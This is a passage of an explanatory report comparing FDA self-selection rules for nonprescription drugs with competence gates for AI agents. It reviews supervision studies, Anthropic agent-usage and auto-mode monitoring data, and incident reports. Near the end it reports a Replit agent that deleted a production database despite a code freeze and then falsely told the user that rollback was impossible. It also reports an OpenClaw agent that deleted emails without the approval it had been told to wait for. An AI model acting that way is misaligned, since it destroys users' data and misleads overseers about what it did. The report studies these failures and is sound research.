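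The application's first answer agreed with a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of participants (confidence interval 88.9% to 92.3%). During treatment, the final outcome for 98.1% matched the clinician's view of whether they should be using the drug. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5%. Adherence was 95% by pill count, which is more convincing evidence than the diaries in the Opill trial but doesn't prove that participants swallowed the pills.

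| Study | What guided people | Who applied the criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTOM | Label and a self-management programme | The buyer, often with a doctor's help | About 46% of users had chosen correctly |
| SELECT | Label with a decision tree, pharmacist available | The buyer | 72% judged correctly, but 75% of would-be buyers were unsuitable |
| TACTiC | Web application | Software | 91% agreement with clinicians |

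The results measure different things, so the table doesn't show that software raised accuracy from 46% or 72% to 91%. TACTiC tested a different drug, with different criteria, on people willing and able to enter their cholesterol results online. It also had no comparison group that used only a label. Still, the improvement is plausible, because the software removed the step where Mevacor's buyers most often failed.

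### Weak points in the trial

The biggest problem is that participants met with a clinician, who could have corrected mistakes or encouraged them to keep taking the pills. Nobody who bought the drug online would have that meeting. This objection applies less to the 90.7% than to the 98.1%, because the 90.7% concerns the answer people got before the meeting. The advisers had raised much the same objection to CUSTOM in 2005, because its users relied heavily on their doctors.

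The fall in cholesterol mainly shows that people took the drug. It is too large to blame on chance, and a change of diet probably couldn't explain most of it, but rosuvastatin would also lower the cholesterol of someone who should never have bought it. Serious medical problems occurred in 27 participants, one of whom died suddenly. The researchers attributed none of these events to the study drug, but without a comparison group they had to rely on their judgement of each case.

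The agreement rate also combines two kinds of error. The software gave about 111 people an answer that differed from the clinician's. Wrongly turning them all away would have denied them some convenience and perhaps a useful drug, while wrongly letting them all through might have harmed some of them. A regulator would also want the deselection rate, as the FDA did for Opill.

Only 4.1% of participants, or about 49 people, had limited literacy, whereas the FDA asks for about a third in label studies. Even if the application worked as well for those 49 as for everyone else, the margin of error for their group would be about eight percentage points either way. A questionnaire is probably easier for such readers than a label with six conditions to combine, but they still have to copy the right number from a laboratory report into the right box.

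The software also depends on honest answers. If the clinician worked from the same numbers as the software, a false blood pressure reading would mislead both, and the trial would count their matching results as agreement. Trial participants have little reason to lie, but a shopper who has just been told "do not use" might go back and change an answer, particularly if the form makes it obvious which one caused the refusal.

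AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin as Crestor, stands to gain from nonprescription sales. It sponsored an earlier study of the approach, published in 2021, and had employees on the research team, according to Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem*. The study found more than 95% agreement with clinicians. The sponsorship doesn't make the result wrong, but the FDA's recount sharply lowered Opill's deselection rate, so an outside review of the disputed cases would be useful here too.

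Even if the software agreed perfectly with clinicians, their guidelines might still recommend statins to the wrong people. In *Statins without a prescription?*, Demasi describes a letter opposing nonprescription statins that she and the cardiologist Robert DuBroff wrote in response to the 2021 study.

### The FDA's rule on extra conditions

Until recently, American law made it hard to sell a drug like this without a prescription, because the label had to give consumers enough information to choose and use the drug properly. In December 2024 the FDA published a rule that allows an additional condition for nonprescription use (ACNU), an extra step that buyers must complete to help them choose the right drug, use it correctly, or both.

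The rule was due to take effect on January 27, 2025. After President Trump ordered a freeze on new regulations, the FDA moved the date to March 21 and then to May 27 (FDA, *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, 2025). The rule has been in force since May 27.

A drug company has to try a label before it can turn to a questionnaire. Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports the order recommended by Theresa Michele, director of the FDA's Office of Nonprescription Drugs. The company first writes a complete label, including the warnings it would prefer to leave out. It then improves the label and tests it on consumers. It should propose an extra condition only if those studies show that the label isn't enough. For AI agents, the same order would mean trying clearer prompts and instructions before adding a gate.

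Michele's ideal candidate drug would need no laboratory tests or monitoring, have simple dosing and cause very few serious side effects. She also suggested that companies ask whether people can easily diagnose the condition from its symptoms. Rosuvastatin does poorly on two of these points, because high cholesterol has no symptoms and TACTiC's software needed blood test results. Michele accepted that few drugs would meet every criterion.

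The company has to submit a separate application, even if the FDA has already approved the prescription version. The label must mention the extra step on the front and back of the package. The FDA also warns people not to take such a drug without completing the step themselves, even if a relative bought it, because the answers describe only the person who gave them. An AI company would have the same problem with a shared account, where a child could use the agent after a parent passed the check.

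Normally a company can't sell the same active ingredient both with and without a prescription unless the products differ in some meaningful way, such as their strength or what they treat. Under the new rule, the extra condition counts as such a difference. Someone the software turns away can therefore still see a doctor and perhaps get the same drug, which makes a wrong refusal less harmful. Few people turned away by an AI company would have a comparable alternative.

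Companies must also report failures of the condition to the FDA after the drug goes on sale. An example would presumably be a website selling the drug to people who hadn't finished the questionnaire. If the company doesn't implement the condition as the FDA approved it, the drug can count as misbranded, which is illegal. AI companies that gate a feature have no comparable duty to tell a regulator when the gate lets the wrong people through.

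### Objections to the rule

The FDA received about 200 comments on its draft. Supporters expected better access to treatment and fewer routine visits to doctors. Several commenters thought the duty to report failures would be too burdensome. The FDA kept the duty but clarified when it applies, to avoid unnecessary reports. It also gave companies more freedom over the wording on the package and where the warning appears on the back, but it still required a separate application.

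The cost of an application may matter more than any of these details. The FDA didn't try to predict how many companies would apply, and assumed that they would apply only if they expected to profit. It estimated that clearer requirements would save the agency and each applicant about $69,000 in meetings. That saving is little help to a company that must first run studies showing that its label fails.

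RAPS reports that the drug industry group PhRMA has since argued that the FDA should use the new rule to pursue switches by working with the companies that hold the original approvals. RAPS also reports that the FDA has asked for comments on how other companies could switch a drug. That could help if the original maker has little reason to seek a switch.

Commenters also raised the role of pharmacists. Catlin and Brass see pharmacists and technology as complementary, since a pharmacist is a credible expert at the place of sale and can help customers see which warnings apply to them. The FDA's rule nevertheless makes the company responsible for carrying out the extra condition, with the advantage that the FDA knows whom to hold accountable. But software that asks fixed questions may miss a remark that would make a pharmacist suspicious, such as a customer's mention of unexplained muscle pain.

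By late July 2026, 14 months after the rule took effect, the FDA listed no approved drugs with an extra condition. In October 2025, Paul Wardle, a consultant quoted by Hayes, expected AstraZeneca to apply first, with Crestor. With no approvals yet, it is unclear how much evidence the FDA will require, or how well an approved condition will work when shoppers encounter it without a research team present.

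### Suitable people and skilled people

TACTiC's software checked whether people were suitable for a drug, not whether they had any skill. Someone could pass without knowing what LDL is if they entered the right number. Mevacor's label had required buyers to apply several medical criteria to themselves. Most of those who wanted the drug did this badly, and the software made that skill unnecessary.

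An AI company could do something similar before an agent starts a long task. Software could check whether the files have a backup, whether the folder contains other people's medical records, and whether the agent can send money. It could then allow the task, refuse it or refer it to someone more experienced. Unlike a health questionnaire, the software could check many of these facts itself, so a user's mistaken belief that she has a backup would not affect the result.

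However, such software would need rules to apply. TACTiC's designers could use medical guidelines, and clinicians could check the answers. If security engineers disagreed about when a beginner may give an agent access to her email, 91% agreement between the software and one of them would mean little.

A suitability check also can't show how well someone will supervise an agent. Unlike a rosuvastatin tablet, which contains the same 5 mg every day, an agent keeps making new decisions after the user passes the check. A user who has a backup and picks a harmless folder may still not notice that the agent has misunderstood her request.

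The FDA's rule allows a test of skill, because an extra condition may concern how people use a drug as well as whether they should take it. Hayes mentions asthma inhalers among the products that might suit the new route. A company could require buyers to demonstrate on camera that they can use the inhaler properly. That would be a full competence gate, and the company would have to show that people who passed the test used the inhaler correctly at home.

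## Experiments on how novices and experts use AI

A competence gate makes sense only if skilled people use AI more safely than unskilled ones. That may depend on which skill they have. Someone who wants an agent to prepare her tax return might know tax law (task knowledge), know how language models work and where they tend to fail (AI knowledge), or have spent months giving agents jobs and catching their mistakes (supervision practice). People can have one of these skills without the others. An accountant, for example, may never have used an agent.

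### Medical chatbots

Many people already consult chatbots about their health without a professional involved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

*CARE-Bench* also cites a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health written descriptions of patients. The chatbot recommended care that was too slow or too limited in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. But the test covered only the chatbot, and a real patient might ignore bad advice and call an ambulance, or leave out a symptom that would have led to good advice.

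To cover both possibilities, researchers have to let members of the public use a chatbot and then score what those people decide to do. Such a study closely resembles an actual-use trial, because the result depends on an untrained person as well as on the product. If participants made one decision about an imaginary patient, though, the test would be easier than using Opill for six months.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that followed a structured process for preparing for a clinician visit. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians who read the conversations rated all the versions similarly safe, but found the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient than the chatbot's.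 People who used the agents also felt prepared and confident about what to ask more often than those who used the chatbot.

Many patients don't know what to bring up, and the structured agents may have supplied that skill. However, feeling prepared is weak evidence of a good decision, and a visit to a clinician includes professional help, which an actual-use trial leaves out.

### Plans that look right

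Supervising an agent means judging what it is about to do as well as what it has written. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct individual actions, some could do both, and some could do neither.

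The table compares the 63 people who had no control with the 60 who had both kinds of control. The "trusted the plan" column covers only those with no control.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no control | Correct result, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
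| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. Trusting the flawed plan for paying a credit card debt did little harm, because the agent usually paid it correctly anyway. Trusting the flawed currency plan did much more harm. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out when nobody could edit the plan. Even with full control, only 13% of people got the right result.

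Full control raised the average success rate only from 54% to 56%. People fixed some of the Japan trips, in which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but they also introduced errors into some alarm plans that had been correct. A competence test for supervisors would therefore have to include cases in which the right decision is to leave the agent alone.

Participants also rated their own experience with language models and with automated assistants, but neither rating was reliably correlated with getting the right result. People with more experience trusted the agent more, and those with more experience of assistants were slightly worse at telling its correct results from its wrong ones (a correlation of −0.20). Perhaps assistants had usually worked for them, or perhaps trusting people use assistants more. Either way, a gate based on how much people had used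 AI would not have helped here.

### Programmers and hidden defects

Knowledge of the task did help in a laboratory study of programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent's code to be correct in two tasks, to have a defect that an automatic check caught in two others, and to have a defect that the check missed in the last two. They told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

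One of the hidden defects was in a function that added up the charges on a member's account but ignored refunds. Someone could find this by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero. Running the supplied example again might not reveal it.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rate was 17% for people who called themselves beginners in Python, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, with two hidden defects each, so their rates amount to about 2 of 12 and 8 of 14. The overall trend was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with agents had no reliable link with success.

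A competence gate depends on this kind of difference, but one that admitted only the advanced programmers would have excluded 29 of the 36 participants, and those it admitted would still have missed about four in ten defects. Success also varied more by task than by person, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The true effect of skill could be larger than the study suggests, because the researchers relied on self-ratings and people often misjudge their own ability.

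Dissanayake and colleagues also examined how the checking went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the compulsory check, so telling them to check the code would have achieved little. In 23 cases their extra checks were generic, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests exposed the defect. In five cases, the person had the evidence on screen but didn't realise what it meant.

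A useful exam would therefore have to assess more than whether people know that agents make mistakes. It could ask them to design a test that would expose a particular mistake and then interpret the output. Both require knowledge of the task, so a single exam for all agent users would be hard to write.

Confidence ratings would not have identified the failures. When participants missed a hidden defect, 79% of the confidence ratings they gave were 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

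Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked. The success rate on hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%, close to the advanced programmers' average for the whole study. If the feedback caused this, a short exercise with feedback could help more people than a gate, without turning anyone away. But the improvement might also have come from practice. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", a hint that someone doing ordinary work wouldn't have.

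The extra care may not last, either. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, an agent's successes could make a certified user careless, just as tiredness can.

### People who already know agents

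In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first studied 12 employees of a large technology company. All were familiar with agents, but none had used the web-browsing agent in the study. Participants had it run three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

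Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The researchers had no group of novices for comparison, so experience may have prevented some other errors, but it clearly wasn't enough to make people reliable.

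Better displays may not solve this. After testing several designs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people in the final study found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

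People who know the risks of AI agents don't always check actions carefully before approving them. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking personal data, and 62% about unsafe commands. But developers who were more concerned didn't consistently review permission prompts more closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

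Sixty-five respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. They may have been more honest about their habits, or their employers may have had other safeguards. But the result is a problem for any gate that treats professional seriousness as a sign of careful supervision. An exam in code review would test a skill that many of these developers had but didn't apply to the agent's actions.

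Expertise may matter most for errors that an agent can't find in its own logs. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments that a person ran with several AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents caught many of the errors themselves, so these low shares don't measure carelessness. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted toward the wrong material structure, and the agents then found and corrected the bias that caused the shift. The agents were often good at tracing problems through code, while the person could judge whether the results made physical sense.

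### Misleading web pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people and agents respond to web pages designed to manipulate visitors. The pages used 16 kinds of trick, including preselected settings and hidden information. Participants either worked alone or watched a browser agent, which they could stop or override.

In 14 of the 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. People could avoid a trick this way without recognising it. When supervising, participants reported noticing nothing in 66% of answers, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One participant said,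 "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

Stopping when something looks odd is a simple rule that a company could probably teach in a few minutes. It requires little knowledge of AI or web design. But people who follow it also abandon some tasks that would have ended well, which would count as lost benefit under the decision rule. That may be acceptable for booking a holiday, but a user who stops an agent halfway through moving a database could make matters worse.

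The result may not carry over to prompt injection. Tang and colleagues' tricks use a page's layout as well as its words, so an attentive person might notice them. But in OpenAI's restaurant example, an attentive user might notice nothing strange until the agent began looking for a password reset code. The user could still stop the agent then, but only if they were still watching.

### Chess players who asked for too much help

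People who can supervise AI well may still choose not to. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 chess students trained on an AI platform for 12 weeks. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. Both groups got tips at important moments, but one could also request help at any time.

Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. Students with the button played better during training but worse in tests without AI. They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that clicking for help made the games less rewarding. They knew they were relying on it too much, but their requests still rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

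Both beginners and advanced players fell into this habit. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, which the researchers took as a sign of motivation, were harmed less by having the button, but they still learned less with it than without it. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference.

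This is consistent with the programming study, in which stronger programmers caught more defects. That study measured whether people could find an error in work they had to hand over, while the chess study measured whether people with a help button held back from using it, and what happened to their skills. A strong player may recognise bad moves very well and still press the button when tired. The developers who reviewed code carefully but approved actions casually seem to have a similar problem.

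The chess result concerns learning rather than safety, but it matters for a gate because the skills needed to check an agent may fade once the agent does most of the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty". Someone who passed a competence test two years ago might fail it today, so a gate based on task knowledge would probably need regular retesting, preferably without AI.

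### Eye screening without a specialist

The developers of one medical AI system, IDx-DR, took the opposite approach and tried to make the operator's skill unnecessary. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best if doctors find the damage early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at a time when fewer than half of Americans with diabetes were having eye examinations on the recommended schedule.

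The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. One part of the software checked the quality of the pictures within seconds, so the operator could retake poor ones. After repeated failures, it recommended drops to widen the pupils. Another part then decided whether the patient needed to see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the pictures.

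About 65% of patients had a full set of usable pictures after the first attempt, and 96% eventually got a result. The system detected 87% of the people whose disease was serious enough for referral and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The detection rate beat the goal of 85%, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 82%, which would count as a miss under the FDA's usual rule for drug labels.

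Operator skill may still matter. An almost identical system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues offer several likely reasons for the lower detection rate in their study, including a more demanding standard of comparison and lower-quality pictures taken by staff with four hours of training. To measure how much the brief training affected detection, they would have needed expert photographers to use the same system on the same patients.

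In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had allowed in any field of medicine. Later systems demanded even less of the operator. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a system that needs only one picture of each eye. With operators who had never photographed a retina before, the system detected 92% to 93% of cases. Several of the researchers work for its maker, AEYE Health.

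To test whether the result depended on who held the camera, three novices each photographed the same 20 or so patients. The results agreed across operators 98% of the time with a desktop camera and 95% with a handheld one. An AI company could run a similar test by giving several beginners the same job and the same agent, then comparing the outcomes. A test with more than three people could also include experts. If everyone got equally good results, there would be little reason to gate that job.

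Making a system easy to operate did not guarantee that clinics would use it much. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that IDx-DR and a second system cleared in 2020 account for less than 0.1% of American diabetic eye screenings. They blame sessions of up to 30 minutes and the need for eye drops in about a quarter of patients, though they are competitors and stand to benefit from these criticisms. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

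Both figures could be right. If about 40 million Americans need a yearly examination and fewer than half get one, 0.1% of the examinations performed is fewer than 20,000 a year, or about 20 for each of 1,000 clinics. The systems can still help particular groups. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

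The maker of IDx-DR also accepts by contract the liability that clinicians would otherwise carry, which is reasonable given its claim that the operator needs no special expertise. An AI company that accepted liability for an agent in this way would have a strong incentive to find out what beginners do with it.

But an eye-screening system has a much easier job than a general-purpose agent. It makes one kind of decision, which researchers can compare with an expert reading. It can reject a blurred photograph, whereas an agent can't always detect that a clearly worded request leaves out something important. An eye specialist also sees every patient the system refers, so a false alarm doesn't lead straight to treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues froze the software before their trial, so the results describe the version they tested.

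### What the experiments leave out

Most participants who oversaw agents did so briefly. He and colleagues expected their study to take about half an hour, and the programming tasks usually lasted a few minutes each. Someone who runs an agent every day has time to learn its weaknesses, but also to get bored. The chess study lasted long enough to show a habit developing, but its participants were trying to learn rather than supervising an agent.

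The stakes were also low. The bank transfers in *Plan-Then-Execute* were simulated, and one of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant and they would check more if the work were serious. But the developers of safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than their colleagues did, so such claims need testing. The X-ray experiments were real, but they can't show how a less expert person would have done.

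Errors were unusually common in the experiments. Half the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were flawed, and so was the agent's first attempt in four of the six programming tasks. If one correct result is enough to make people relax, they may be much worse at catching errors from an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks. The number of accidents could still fall, because there would be fewer errors to miss.

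AI companies have also replaced many of the models used in these experiments. The experiment by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, and a current agent would be unlikely to leave out half of a simple currency order. The failure rates therefore don't apply to agents now on sale. People's tendency to trust a plausible plan may outlast these particular mistakes, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to know.

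Finally, the measures of skill were weak. The programmers rated their own Python ability, and He et al. and Dissanayake et al. asked people how much experience they had with AI tools. They didn't test beforehand how well anyone could catch an agent's mistakes, the skill a competence gate would most need to measure.

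## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

AI companies' own records cover months of real work with agents, unlike the experiments on supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, some with Claude Code and some through the company's public API, which other developers use to build their own agents.

### How habits change with experience

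People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

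These differences may partly reflect who keeps using the product. The data include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from 25 minutes or less in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements all contributed.

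### Risky and irreversible actions

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that use the API. About 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

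Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain jobs, and most emails to customers do no harm. But nearly half the actions in the sample were software engineering, where people can often test a change before releasing it. The share of irreversible actions could rise as agents do more work in sales or finance.

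### Better supervisors or complacent ones?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching what the agent does and intervening when something goes wrong. If so, they supervise more efficiently, and a rule that made them approve every action would annoy them without making anyone safer.

The same figures could also mean that people get used to the agent and stop checking what it does. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that experienced users in the study grant the agent more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". Anthropic's own *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

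The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could reflect longer turns, which give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. If the same were true of new and experienced users, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, about once per 133 actions compared with once per 100 for new users. This is only an illustration, because the interruption data groups people by number of sessions and the expertise study groups them by skill at the task.

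Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who had already got enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have had less to correct.

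To tell which reading is right, a company would need to know whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose two users each stop 9% of turns. When the agent is about to do damage, one stops it 60 times in 100 and the other nine. Only the first is supervising, because the second stops harmful turns no more often than any others. The company could also compare serious accidents per thousand actions between new and experienced users doing similar work. Ideally, it would follow the same people over time, so that users quitting didn't skew the results.

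### A dangerous command among the prompts

Another way to separate them is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked the same commands. Its totals imply the following results:

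| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

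This is good evidence that people tire of prompts within a session. It is weaker evidence of what months of experience do, because Anthropic didn't compare beginners with veterans. The testers also had none of their own work at stake.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions must be much lower.

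Later records will be harder to interpret, because people who have auto mode by default haven't shown that they trust the agent. Even in manual mode, some commands could run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing this, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command.

### Skill at the task

Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's skill at that task, so an accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which reconciliation rules the program had to enforce. The study then compared sessions of similar type and value.

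| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. If safety follows the same pattern, a gate could set a low bar and still get most of the benefit. It shouldn't rely on job titles. People in software jobs reached success backed by firm evidence in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. That gap is much smaller than the one between novices and the rest.

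These results are somewhat circular. Anthropic had a model judge both skill and success from the same transcript, and one sign of low skill was that Claude kept correcting the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make a competent user look like a novice.

The study also measured whether sessions succeeded, not whether they caused harm. A novice who gives up after an hour has wasted time but may not have damaged anything, while an expert gives the agent more to do with each instruction and so more opportunities to cause damage. More than three-quarters of novices' sessions at least partly succeeded, so a gate that excluded novices would block a lot of useful work, and the study does not show how many accidents the gate would prevent.

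### Replit and the deleted database

Incident reports describe harm, and sometimes the user's skill. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes programs from plain-language instructions. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that after nine days of work, Lemkin declared a code freeze and returned to find that the agent had deleted the app's database of business contacts.

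The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback did work. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, lists database changes among the things a rollback affects.

A competence gate might have helped, depending on what it tested. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but telling an agent not to do something doesn't take away its ability to do it. An exam could teach that in a few minutes. An experienced developer would probably also have kept the agent away from live data and checked the rollback before believing the data was gone. But a gate that required this much knowledge would exclude many people who use Replit because they can't program.

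A safer default would have protected him without requiring him to pass an exam. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". If the agent can't reach the live database, the user doesn't need to know how it differs from the development one.

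The backup limited the damage, although the agent's false answer nearly made it useless. A better model might have obeyed the freeze and given the right answer about the rollback. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but if the model were the only safeguard, one mistake could still delete the contacts.

### OpenClaw's warning label

*OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)* reproduces the set-up text for OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers. The text tells people not to run the program if they aren't comfortable with basic security and access control, and advises them to ask someone experienced for help before enabling tools. Shadow, one of the project's maintainers, wrote more bluntly on Discord that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line.

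*Who is OpenClaw for?*, a blog post, points out that a single pasted command starts the installation and a guided menu does much of the rest. It argues that people who can follow these steps often don't understand the security consequences of what they have allowed. The installation process therefore unintentionally screens users for the ability to follow steps rather than for an understanding of security. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier still but didn't switch on the sandbox automatically.

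The project would need a self-selection study to find out whether the warning works. People who don't know what access control is may not realise that the warning applies to them, like the Opill participant who thought her bleeding was normal.

### The safety researcher's inbox

The best-known OpenClaw accident happened to Summer Yue, who wasn't the kind of user the warning was aimed at. She was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. It started deleting emails anyway. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

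In a message that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, and the instruction to wait got lost. She had also deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

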